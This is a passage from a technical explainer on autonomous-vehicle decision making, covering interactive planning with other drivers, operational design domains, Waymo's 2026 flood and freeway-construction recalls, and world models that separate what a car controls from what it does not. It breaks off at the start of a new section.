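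The simulated driver in the strategic game is only roughly rational. The probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its long-term value to that driver, so the driver is more likely to choose better actions but can still choose bad ones.

Fisac and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a two-lane motorway with a simulated human driver. In one scenario, the automated car started behind the human's car in the next lane and had to merge in front of it. With the tactical planner alone, the car overtook but never merged, while with the two-level planner it did both. In an overtaking scenario, the car with only the tactical planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. Letting that planner look two seconds ahead did not help, because it still predicted that the human would accommodate a plan the human could not see.

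They also tried adding the derivative from Sadigh's method, the term for influence through the other driver. In the harder merge, the car then cut in before it had finished passing, and the two cars collided. This is one simulated scenario, but it shows what can go wrong when a planner assumes in advance that people will make way.

Whether the car overtook also depended on confidence in the human model. It overtook with the setting used in the main tests, but stayed behind when the researchers made the simulated driver much less predictable. The planner declined the manoeuvre without a separate rule for doing so.

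Computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles in the game, and Fisac and colleagues considered only two. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a graph of who affects whom to select a few road users as players. In simulated junction crossings, they report less needless waiting than with the usual approach of playing a separate game against each road user. They did not test the method with people.

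### Selfish and considerate drivers

If every driver cared only about their own progress, nobody would brake to let another car turn. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation, an angle *φ* that sets how much weight a person gives to someone else's reward:

*utility = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other's reward)*

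A driver is egoistic when the angle *φ* is 0 degrees, prosocial at 45 and purely altruistic at 90. A driver with a negative angle gains from the other's loss. Suppose the oncoming driver loses 2 units of reward by giving way and the ego vehicle gains 3. The driver gives way if 3 sin *φ* is greater than 2 cos *φ*, which is true above about 34 degrees, so a prosocial driver would yield but an egoistic one would not.

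The ego vehicle estimates another driver's angle *φ* by predicting what drivers with different angles would do and comparing those predictions with what the driver does. Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. Their baseline model treated the other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Modelling the drivers as purely selfish players in a game reduced the mean squared error in position by 5 per cent from that baseline. Using the best fixed angle for each interaction reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle throughout the merge reduced it by 25 per cent. Merging drivers also tended to be more competitive than those already in the lane.

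In a simulated left turn, the automated car used the estimate to decide when to go. It let two egoistic cars pass, then turned through the gap that opened when a third car slowed down.

The angle can change within seconds, unlike a personality trait. In one recorded merge, a driver first refused to open a gap, then dropped back, then closed up again once the other car was in. The estimate is also imprecise until the two cars begin to affect each other, so the ego vehicle may have to start negotiating without a reliable one. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) adds that some rewards do not divide neatly into one's own and the other's, since avoiding a crash, for example, benefits both drivers.

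### Seeing a merge is different from making one

All of these planners need to know how people will respond to a particular plan. This is hard to learn from recorded traffic, the obvious source, because the drivers in the recordings were watching each other.

Suppose a company has logged 1,000 encounters in which a driver wanted to merge in front of another car. At first, the other drivers all look alike. Over the next second, 400 begin to slow down for reasons unrelated to the merging car, and 600 keep their speed. The merging driver watches this and then decides whether to merge.

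| What the other driver did first | Encounters | Merges | Gave way after a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began to slow down | 400 | 380 | 380 |
| Kept their speed | 600 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 385 |

In these logs, 385 of the 400 merges ended with the other driver giving way, or 96 per cent. A model trained to predict the other car from the ego vehicle's future path would learn that figure. Now suppose the planner asks at the start of an encounter what will happen if it merges in one second regardless. The 40 per cent who were slowing anyway will let it in. Of the other 60 per cent, only a quarter will:

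*P(give way | do(merge)) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55*

The word "do" marks an intervention, in which the ego vehicle fixes its action instead of choosing it in response to the other driver. The chance of conflict estimated from the logs is 4 per cent, but the real figure is 45 per cent. Merging causes only 15 per cent of all drivers to slow down, because another 40 per cent would have slowed anyway. That 15 per cent is a quarter of the drivers who would not otherwise have slowed, but this estimate is uncertain because it rests on 20 merges, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 per cent.

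Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, identify this error in models that predict other road users' behaviour from the ego vehicle's planned path. Such a model in effect assumes that the other driver knows the plan. In their simulated example, a human-driven car and a robot car are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human is moving at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, and the robot then accelerates hard. The forecast conditioned on the robot's plan predicts that the human always gives way and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues ran the same plan in the simulation, the human sometimes kept going, and when the human did yield, braking began much later than the forecast implied.

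Tang and colleagues also looked for the error in Trajectron++, a widely used prediction network, using recorded traffic from the nuScenes dataset. A driver cannot react to what the ego vehicle has not yet done, so the ego vehicle's path from two to six seconds ahead should not help predict the other car's movement in the first two seconds. They measured how much each part of the path contributed using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among its inputs. For the error in predicted final position, the second and third parts each received about a third as much credit as the first. After the researchers blocked the connection that leaked the future path, that credit fell to almost zero.

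A developer choosing by a standard score, the likelihood a network gives to what really happened, would pick the faulty network, which overestimates the ego vehicle's influence on other drivers. It improved that score by 13 per cent over a version with no access to the ego vehicle's path, while the corrected network improved it by only 5 per cent. Blocking the leak does not fully solve the problem, because a planner can still query the network about manoeuvres that hardly appear in the data.

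*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes a more direct approach, which predicts what a driver would do if the ego vehicle were absent and attributes any difference from that prediction to the ego vehicle. This is a simplification, because the driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead. Developers cannot fully determine from recordings what caused a driver's behavior, which is one reason they want test simulators with reactive traffic and learned models that generate video of other cars responding.

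### Keeping both options open

In the logged encounters, the experienced drivers did well because they waited a second before deciding. A planner can do the same. Contingency planning gives the ego vehicle a single first stretch of path, followed by a separate branch for each thing the other driver might do. *RACP* (2024) chooses the whole tree by minimising a cost that amounts to

*J = J₀(0 to s) + sum over k, of p(k) · Jₖ(s to T)*

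*J₀* is the cost of the shared stretch, *s* is the time when the branches separate, and *T* is the end of the plan. *p(k)* is the probability that the driver does *k*, and *Jₖ* is the cost of the branch for that case.

If *s* is zero, the car has to pick a branch at once, which makes sense only if it already knows the driver's intention. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, notes that if *s* lies beyond the end of the plan, a single path has to suit every possible behaviour. That brings back much of the old caution.

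*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates how long the car can put off choosing between branches. It compares the branches that make the most and least progress, and finds the last moment from which the car could still reach either one by accelerating or braking as hard as possible.

On the street with the parked truck, suppose the ego vehicle is creeping forward at 2 metres per second and is six metres from entering the oncoming lane. It takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared on the wet road, so it needs about 1.7 metres to stop. It can therefore creep for another 2.2 seconds and still stop before the oncoming lane. If the oncoming driver takes a second to notice and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, they will have slowed from 15 to about 12.6 metres per second by then,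 a change that good sensors can detect.

Suppose passing takes 3 seconds, waiting for a clear road takes 20, and creeping forward first adds 1 second to either. If six in ten drivers give way, the choices compare like this:

| Plan | Delay if the driver gives way | Delay if not | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a clear road | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Creep forward, then decide | 4 s | 21 s | 10.8 s |
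| Commit to passing now | 3 s | Possible head-on crash | Not comparable |

Creeping forward is better than waiting as long as more than about one driver in seventeen gives way. It can therefore be a good choice even if the planner badly misjudges how likely drivers are to give way, and a mistake wastes time rather than causing a crash. Whether the planner should commit to the pass, however, depends entirely on that estimate.

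The driver may also have slowed for the brown water or the dark signal, and might speed up again. Many contingency planners rely on the other driver's intention being clear by the time the plan's branches separate, which is optimistic here. The ego vehicle should therefore be able to drop back behind the truck during the first part of the pass, as the fail-safe method requires.

Sometimes an automated car can't learn how another driver will respond until it moves. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) includes a simulated left turn across an oncoming car that may or may not yield, and the automated car has to enter the junction to signal that it is turning. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates the futures of all the vehicles together, so other cars' movements are part of the plan. These futures share a first stretch and then branch. Such a model also learns from recordings, so its designers have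 to guard against the mistake that Tang and colleagues found.

### How assertive should a car be?

The more reliably a car brakes, the more tempting it is for other drivers to cut in front of it. Suppose cutting in saves five seconds, and a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. On average, a driver then loses about five seconds by cutting in front of a human who fails to brake one time in 100, but gains almost five by cutting in front of an automated car that fails one time in 10,000.

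Schwarting and colleagues warn that conservative driving leaves automated cars vulnerable to aggressive drivers. They also cite an analysis of incidents in California in which human drivers had rear-ended the automated vehicle in 57 per cent of crashes, often because it did something unexpected. That is a good reason to make cars more predictable, but it is weak evidence that drivers exploit the cars' caution. A driver who runs into a car that brakes unexpectedly has usually misjudged it, and crash reports omit the times someone cut in without causing a crash.

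The stronger case for assertive driving is that a car that never claims a gap holds up the traffic behind it, and other drivers cannot tell what it will do. But a car can be assertive without being selfish. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) tested an automated car at six levels of selfishness in a merging study with 21 people. A car that balanced both drivers' rewards shortened the merge for both of them.

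Pressure works only on people who notice it and can respond, and it easily becomes unpleasant. In one simulation by Fisac and colleagues, the planner generated a tactic that nobody had programmed, which was to drive up close behind someone because this might make them change lanes. The researchers call this tailgating, which a human driver should not do either. They note that solving the game does not require aggressive driving, because designers choose the reward and can penalise plans that force other people into abrupt manoeuvres.

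A reasonable compromise is to let a car influence other drivers to save time, but never rely on that influence for safety. The car could signal, creep forward and start to enter a gap while it can still retreat, then commit only once the other driver's response has made the gap safe. People could still take advantage of such a car, and a simulator study with ten volunteers cannot show how commuters will behave after meeting the same fleet every morning for a year.

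## How does a car represent conditions it cannot change?

By edging out, a car may persuade an oncoming driver to slow down, but it cannot change brown water on the road or a dark traffic signal. The planner must therefore determine whether the car can drive safely in those conditions. Designers decide much of this in advance, when they write the operational design domain (ODD).

### Writing down an ODD

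Early ODDs were short. In 2018 California gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered driving by day and night, and in fog, on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. This description doesn't specify how thick the fog may be, and it doesn't exclude a city street under half a metre of water.

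ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives engineers a fuller checklist in three groups:

- **Scenery** covers the places and structures around the car, such as road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions, signs, tunnels and temporary roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions** include wind, rain and snow, particles such as fog and smoke, the amount of light, and radio connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the ego vehicle itself, including its speed.

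The standard groups things by what they are, regardless of what the car can do about them. The category "dynamic elements" includes both the ego vehicle's speed, which the car can control, and traffic, which it can only influence. The grouping also separates some causes from their effects. Rain is an environmental condition, but a flooded road surface is part of the scenery category. An ODD that excludes heavy rain therefore does not exclude flooding that remains after the rain stops.

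Each entry then needs a limit that somebody can check, with a number where possible. An ODD for the street with the parked truck might include these:

| Group | Attribute | Limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads | Mapped streets with limits up to 50 km/h | Map and position |
| Scenery | Surface | Dry or wet, with no water deeper than 5 cm | Cameras, lidar, flood warnings |
| Scenery | Junctions | Signs or signals; a dark signal counts as an all-way stop | Cameras, map |
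| Scenery | Roadworks | None that close the car's lane | Cameras, list of planned closures |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 7.6 mm per hour | Rain sensor, weather service |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 100 m | Cameras, lidar |
| Dynamic | Other road users | Any, except a person directing traffic by hand | Cameras |
| Dynamic | Own speed | Up to 50 km/h, or 30 km/h in rain above 2.5 mm per hour | Wheel sensors |

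Meteorologists commonly call rain heavy above 7.6 millimetres per hour. Under this ODD the car may handle the truck, and also the dark signal if it recognises the signal and stops. The five-centimetre limit on water is precise, but the car cannot tell whether the brown water is deeper than that. A designer could replace the limit with one the car can check, such as excluding any water that hides the lane markings. The car would then turn back from many harmless puddles, but it could apply the rule.

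In California the ODD is also part of a company's permit. In a letter dated 21 November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an amendment to Waymo's deployment, including which vehicle model Waymo may use in each ODD. Waymo appended the letter to a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission.

### Checking the conditions now

During the drive, a part of the software called a monitor compares the ODD with the conditions on the road. Let *D* be the set of conditions that the ODD allows, and *z*, as before, the conditions beyond the car's reach. The monitor lets the drive continue as long as

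*P(z is in D | h) ≥ 1 − ε*

where *h* is everything the car has observed and *ε* is the small chance of error that the designers accept. Suppose the evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that the water is shallow. With *ε* at one in a thousand, the car stays out, although the water is probably harmless.

A flooded street matters only if the car's route goes through it, so the monitor should check conditions along the whole route, not only near the car.

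Some exits from the car's permitted operating conditions are easy to predict. The monitor can use a map and an almanac to calculate the time left before the car reaches the edge of its service area or night falls. A weather service may give an hour's notice of heavy rain. Other exits first show up as symptoms, such as a drop in lidar range or wheel slip. Designers usually add a margin and set a stricter limit for resuming than for stopping. Otherwise, a car with a rain limit of 7.6 millimetres per hour would repeatedly stop and resume when rainfall hovered around that rate.

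A car can also recognise too late that it is leaving the conditions it can handle. A car travelling at the speed limit of 40 miles per hour (64 kilometres per hour) on a wet road needs about 62 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If it can identify deep water only from 30 metres away, it will still be travelling at about 31 miles per hour when it reaches the water. To stop in time, it would have to approach at no more than 27 miles per hour. The car therefore has to slow down in places where floods are likely before any water is in view.

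Conditions can change faster than any car can respond. For example, a power cut may turn off a traffic light when the car is only 10 metres from the junction.

Engineers worry most about cases where the car leaves its intended operating conditions and the monitor doesn't detect it. A monitor often depends on the same perception software as the planner. If that software misses a "ramp closed" sign, the monitor has no evidence of a closure and will rate the road as normal with high confidence. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to a neural network can help, but an image of an empty ramp looks familiar even when the software has left one small sign off its list of objects.

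A second source of information is the better protection here, and California now requires one for emergencies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let officials mark out an area during a public safety incident and notify the operators. Autonomous vehicles may not enter the area, and those already inside must leave. The car then doesn't have to work out from flashing lights and tape that a street is closed. This only works if an official has time to draw the boundary, which seems more likely for a large fire than for a broken-down lorry.

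### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

An ODD is a list of assumptions, and engineers can connect it formally to what the car promises in return. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Ufuk Topcu and Richard Murray did this in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (2012). They divide all the variables in a driving problem in two. Environment variables, *e*, are those the system does not set, such as the position of an obstacle. System variables, *s*, are those it does, such as the car's own position. A specification then has roughly this form:

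*if A(e) always holds, and F(e) holds again and again, then G(e, s) always holds, and P(e, s) holds again and again*

*A* might be "no water on the route is deeper than five centimetres" and *F* "the junction becomes clear". *G* is a safety guarantee, such as "the car never hits anything", and *P* is a progress guarantee, such as "the car reaches its next stop". *P* depends on *F* because no controller can get a car safely through a junction that never clears.

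Software then searches for a strategy that keeps both promises whatever the environment does within the assumptions. This is a game similar to the one in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but played over a finite list of situations. If no such strategy exists, the engineers learn before any car has driven that their specification is impossible. The number of situations grows quickly, since 20 yes-or-no facts about the surroundings make about a million combinations for each position of the car. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray therefore split the problem into a chain of shorter problems, each of which moves the car closer to its goal.

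In their driving example, the car has to get past obstacles on a network of roads. They assume that obstacles never block a road completely and always first appear at least a set distance from the car. These assumptions are reasonable, but a flash flood can break both.

An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Once the water turns out to be deep, *A* is false, and the car could drive straight in without violating its specification. The proof therefore provides no useful guarantee about the car's behavior when its assumptions fail, which is when a good decision matters most.

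The car can also escape a guarantee by violating an assumption about something it can influence. Suppose the specification assumes that the oncoming driver keeps a steady speed. The car could cut in and force that driver to brake, which would make the assumption false and release the car from its own guarantee. It cannot do this with an assumption about rain, because it cannot affect the rain. Engineers who write assumptions about other drivers have to check that the controller does not satisfy the specification by breaking those assumptions.

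A practical remedy is to add a second guarantee with weaker assumptions. The first might cover the whole trip if all the water on the route is shallow. The second would cover only stopping before the water, and would assume working brakes, enough grip to brake at 3 metres per second squared, and a monitor that recognises the water from at least 62 metres away when the car is travelling at 40 miles per hour. The second guarantee depends mostly on the monitor, but it gives the engineers a specific distance to test.

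### Hazards missing from the list

No team can list every condition that its car might be unable to handle. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), addresses this problem. It covers harm that occurs even though nothing in the car has broken. Such harm may result from an incomplete specification, or from a sensor or algorithm that performs too poorly for the situation.

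A central idea in ISO 21448 is the triggering condition, a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a reaction which contributes to harm. Examples include brown water that looks like wet asphalt and a gap wide enough for a car between two cones. A weakness in the software may have been there for years, but it does no harm until a car meets the condition that exposes it.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers must fix known hazards and test the fixes. They must also search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and extensive driving, and each one they find becomes a known hazard. They will never find them all, so they aim to reduce the remaining risk to a level they can justify, and to keep watching for hazards after the cars go on sale or into service.

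Rare triggering conditions take a long time to discover. Suppose an arrangement of cones that confuses the software turns up on average once in five million miles. A test programme of one million miles has only an 18 per cent chance of encountering it. A commercial fleet of 4,500 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter it about every 11 days. Operators will therefore discover some hazards only in public service, however careful they were beforehand.

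Under ISO 21448, once engineers know of a triggering condition, they can improve the sensors or software, restrict where and when the function works, or hand control to a person. Waymo's recalls in 2026 relied mostly on improvements and restrictions. These recalls rarely involve a workshop because Waymo owns the cars and can change their software or permitted routes remotely, but it must still report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. These reports are the manufacturers' own accounts.

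### The flood in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, and nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The car detected the water and recognized that it might be too deep, so perception had done much of its job. The failure was in the decision that followed. Slowing down is useful if it gives the car time to resolve the doubt, but a car that is still unsure at the edge of the water should stop. The report describes the defect as a vehicle that may slow but not stop on higher-speed roads, and leaves the space for its cause blank.

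The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Traffic Technology Today quotes the company as also working on "additional software safeguards". In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report.

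Narrowing the ODD works fairly well for flooding, since forecasters can often warn of intense rain and local people know which roads flood. It means fewer rides in bad weather, when customers may want them most. It would not help when a water main bursts on a sunny day, so the car itself also has to learn to stop for floodwater.

### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks caused Waymo longer-lasting problems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs they did not recognise and entered planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made operational changes to improve awareness of closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

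The report gives two explanations for the second group. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These problems have different fixes. Suppose a planner estimates a 30 per cent chance that a lane is closed and assigns a penalty of 10 to entering a closed lane. The expected penalty is 3, so if braking hard behind a slow lorry has a penalty of 5, the car will enter the lane. Better recognition would raise the estimated chance of a closure. Better priorities would raise the penalty for entering a closed lane, and a penalty of 100 would keep the car out even if the estimate stayed at 30 per cent.

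Waymo's remedy for 3,871 vehicles included new software that improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to enable more remote assistance for cars that had entered one. The company said it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while it made the improvements (Quartz, 2026). Updates began on 16 June and freeway rides on 25 June.

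In June, Waymo mainly improved recognition and then widened the ODD again, but the improvement was not enough. Recall documents filed in November describe eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

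The June update's benefit is hard to measure. The first report describes 13 entries in just over five weeks, and later reporting describes 11 in just under six. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, we cannot tell whether the rate fell, but the later entries show that a serious problem remained after the update.

The entries also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. Human drivers misread roadworks too, but their mistakes vary more from driver to driver. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one misreads an arrangement of cones, the next is likely to do the same. Shared software also makes repeat entries easier to prevent, because an operator that notices the first one can close the road on every other car's map within minutes.

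### The traffic break and California's order

According to Rivers, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a police traffic break a day after three of the company's cars had driven into a construction zone. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while a crew clears debris or an accident further on. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder to get around the patrol cars, and an officer swerved in front of it to force it to slow down.

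Police signal a traffic break only through how they drive their patrol cars, and nothing on the map or at the roadside marks it. A planner that classed the patrol cars as slow traffic would likely try to pass them, and might even predict that they would make room. The car can influence a patrol car, since the officer did react to it, but here it must treat the officer's decision as fixed, like a closed road. The June software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That condition may not be met where police are slowing traffic.

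The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said in a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" with workers and equipment, which had continued after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The DMV specifically cited the traffic break and three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, but KQED places them in the week of the order, which fits the three incidents on 9 November in the recall documents.

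Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five of the metropolitan areas where it offered them, out of the 15 it served. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that the company wanted to evaluate its performance and was working with the DMV to return to freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must first prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

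On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy at the end of the month, and for now the company has removed freeways from the ODD. This also removes the problem of freeway traffic breaks. The cars can follow this restriction reliably because every freeway ramp is on the map, whereas a restriction on closed lanes alone would require the cars to recognize them, which they had failed to do.

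Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reports, and points to its crash record, saying that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury. A fair judgement of the service has to include this large difference. But it is an average over all the miles the cars have driven without a human driver, and Waymo had offered the public freeway rides for only about a year. The closed-lane entries caused no collisions, so they do not appear in crash figures. A car can be much safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and still endanger a road crew, who rely on every driver to stay out of closed lanes. The DMV's decision to stop only the freeway driving seems proportionate to that evidence.

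### When the officer disappears from view

The other November recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

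The car had recognised the officer, so the missing piece was probably closer to memory. An order to stop remains in force when a bus drives between the officer and the car. Suppose officers hold a line of traffic for 30 seconds on average, and are equally likely to release it at any moment. After two seconds without a view, the probability that the order still stands is

*e^(−2/30) ≈ 0.94*

Software that uses only the current camera image would in effect set the probability to zero. Even after 30 seconds it is 37 per cent, far too high for the car to drive off, so the car should wait until it can see the officer again, or ask a remote assistant.

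Waymo addressed this defect by improving the software, without changing the ODD. It completed the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Such updates may not always work. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA has opened a query into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles over cars that passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations happened after Waymo deployed an update meant to prevent them.

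Hogan raises a harder case, in which the police direct a robotaxi onto a freeway it is not allowed to use. The car would then have to either disobey an officer or leave its ODD, and neither a better camera nor a narrower ODD would prevent this conflict.

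## Can a learned model separate what the car controls from what it does not?

Engineers who write an ODD already know that steering a car does not change the weather. A neural network, by contrast, has to use driving video and a record of the car's commands to learn which changes in the images the commands caused.

Most world models leave this entirely to training. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define such a model by the probability it gives to the next state, observation and reward. The part that matters here is

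*p(s′ | s, u)*

where *s* is everything the model keeps track of and *u* is the car's command. The formula lets any part of the next state depend on the command. If drivers in the training data often slow down just before it rains, the model may learn that slowing down makes rain more likely.

### Taking the outside world out of the equation

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call part of a state exogenous if the agent's actions have no effect on it, even indirectly. Let *z* be the exogenous part and *x* everything else. The prediction then splits into two factors:

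*p(x′, z′ | x, z, u) = p(z′ | z) · p(x′ | x, z, u)*

The first factor contains neither *u* nor *x*, so nothing the car does can change the rain. The second factor still contains *z*, because rain can change how the car brakes.

Dietterich and colleagues wanted to speed up reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from the rewards. Suppose the reward is the sum of one part that depends only on *z* and another that can depend on everything. The expected total reward then splits in the same way:

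*V(x, z) = A(z) + B(x, z)*

No choice of actions changes *A*, so the actions that are best for *B* are best overall, and the learner can ignore the noise in *A*. For example, suppose a robotaxi's journey times vary by 60 seconds (one standard deviation) because of traffic it cannot affect, and by 10 seconds because of its own driving. Under the paper's bound, estimating the average to within 5 seconds with 95 per cent confidence takes 2,960 trips with both sources of variation, but only 80 if the traffic variation is removed. This assumes that the two sources are unrelated. If they tend to cancel out, removing one can make the estimate worse.

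When nobody has labelled the exogenous part of the state, Dietterich and colleagues search recorded transitions for the largest *z* that meets two conditions. Once *z* is known, *x* and *u* must add almost nothing to the forecast of *z′*, and *x* and *z* together must be enough to rebuild the original state. The method greatly sped up learning on some test problems but not on others.

By this definition, the oncoming car on the flooded street is not exogenous, because its driver may brake when the ego vehicle edges out. It belongs in *x* with the ego vehicle's own speed. A two-way split therefore doesn't separate what the ego vehicle can only influence from what it controls.

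Denoised MDP, a method from 2022, also considers whether information matters to the reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem.) *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes the resulting four types, which for a car might look like this:

| | Matters to the reward | Does not matter |
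|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The car's speed | The position of its wipers |
| Not controllable | The depth of the water | The shape of the clouds |

Denoised MDP defines useful information as information that is both controllable and relevant to reward. That definition may suit a robot arm working in front of a flickering television. Taken literally, though, it would discard the depth of water on the road, which a car cannot change but needs to know.

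### Three branches

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream*, keep the uncontrollable part and use it to choose actions. Their system builds on Dreamer, which learns a world model from images and then trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, inside the model's predictions. Iso-Dream divides the world model into three branches:

- The action-conditioned branch predicts the controllable state from its previous value and the command, *p(x′ | x, u)*.
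- The action-free branch predicts everything else that moves, *p(z′ | z)*. In driving, this includes other vehicles.
- The static branch stores the unchanging background, which it takes from the first few frames.

Each of the two branches that model motion produces an image and a mask, which sets how much that branch contributes to each pixel. The static branch supplies the rest. Training compares the combined image with the real one.

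Pan and colleagues use inverse dynamics to push the effects of commands into the controllable branch. A small network looks at two successive controllable states and estimates which command came between them. Training penalizes the world model for this network's errors, so the controllable state has to include the effects of steering and braking.

However, this test doesn't keep other movement out of the controllable state, because adding traffic to that state doesn't make the command harder to estimate. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that the action-conditioned branch sometimes learned nearly everything and the action-free branch almost nothing, which they call training collapse.

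The improved system, Iso-Dream++, counters this problem by feeding both branches made-up commands, such as steering left and steering right from the same starting point. Training maximises the variance of the predicted next states across these commands in the action-conditioned branch and minimises it in the action-free branch.

### Letting the car affect other drivers

Strictly applied, this split would prevent the ego vehicle from ever influencing another driver. Iso-Dream++ therefore adds a dependency gate, a small network that looks at both states and outputs either 0 or 1. At 0, other vehicles carry on independently. At 1, their next state also depends on the ego vehicle's state:

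*p(z′ | z, x)*

For example, the gate might open when the ego vehicle moves into another car's lane and close once the other driver has made room.

Iso-Dream++ runs the action-free branch several steps ahead before choosing an action. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the predicted states most relevant to the car's present state, and the policy uses the result to choose a command. This avoids simulating many possible commands, but the preview is therefore the same for every command the car might choose. The gate applies only to the first step of the preview, and it uses the car's present position because the next one is not yet known. The policy can still learn that pulling out makes others slow down, because it trains on many predicted steps and the gate can open at each one.

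### Results on a simulated motorway

Pan and colleagues tested Iso-Dream++ on a motorway in the driving simulator CARLA with 30 other moving vehicles. The score is metres of progress minus penalties for collisions and steering. After 500,000 steps of experience, Iso-Dream++ scored about 60, compared with 25 for Denoised MDP and 10 for DreamerV2, which does not separate what the car controls from what it does not.

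In tests with parts of the system removed, the car did much worse without the preview, although looking 10 or 15 steps ahead was no better than looking 5 ahead. Removing the static branch lowered the score by about 15 per cent. Without the gate, the car tended to stay behind the vehicle in front in heavy traffic, because the model did not predict that other vehicles would slow down for a lane change.

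The split also helped when the lighting changed. Pan and colleagues trained the system on daytime driving, kept the action-free branch and continued training on nighttime driving. This worked considerably better than starting from scratch, presumably because traffic moves much the same way after dark. DreamerV2 gained little from daytime training.

These differences are large, but the test was limited. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, all the driving was in one simulated town, and the score does not show how often the car crashed.

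A more basic difficulty was that the camera was fixed to the car, so steering shifted the whole image, and the action-conditioned branch learned to represent mountains and trees even though the car cannot move them. Other vehicles' movement in the image combines their own motion with the camera's, and both branches' masks covered them to some degree. The system had therefore learned to separate causes of change in the image, which only partly overlaps with separating what the car can and cannot affect.

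### Using what the car already knows about itself

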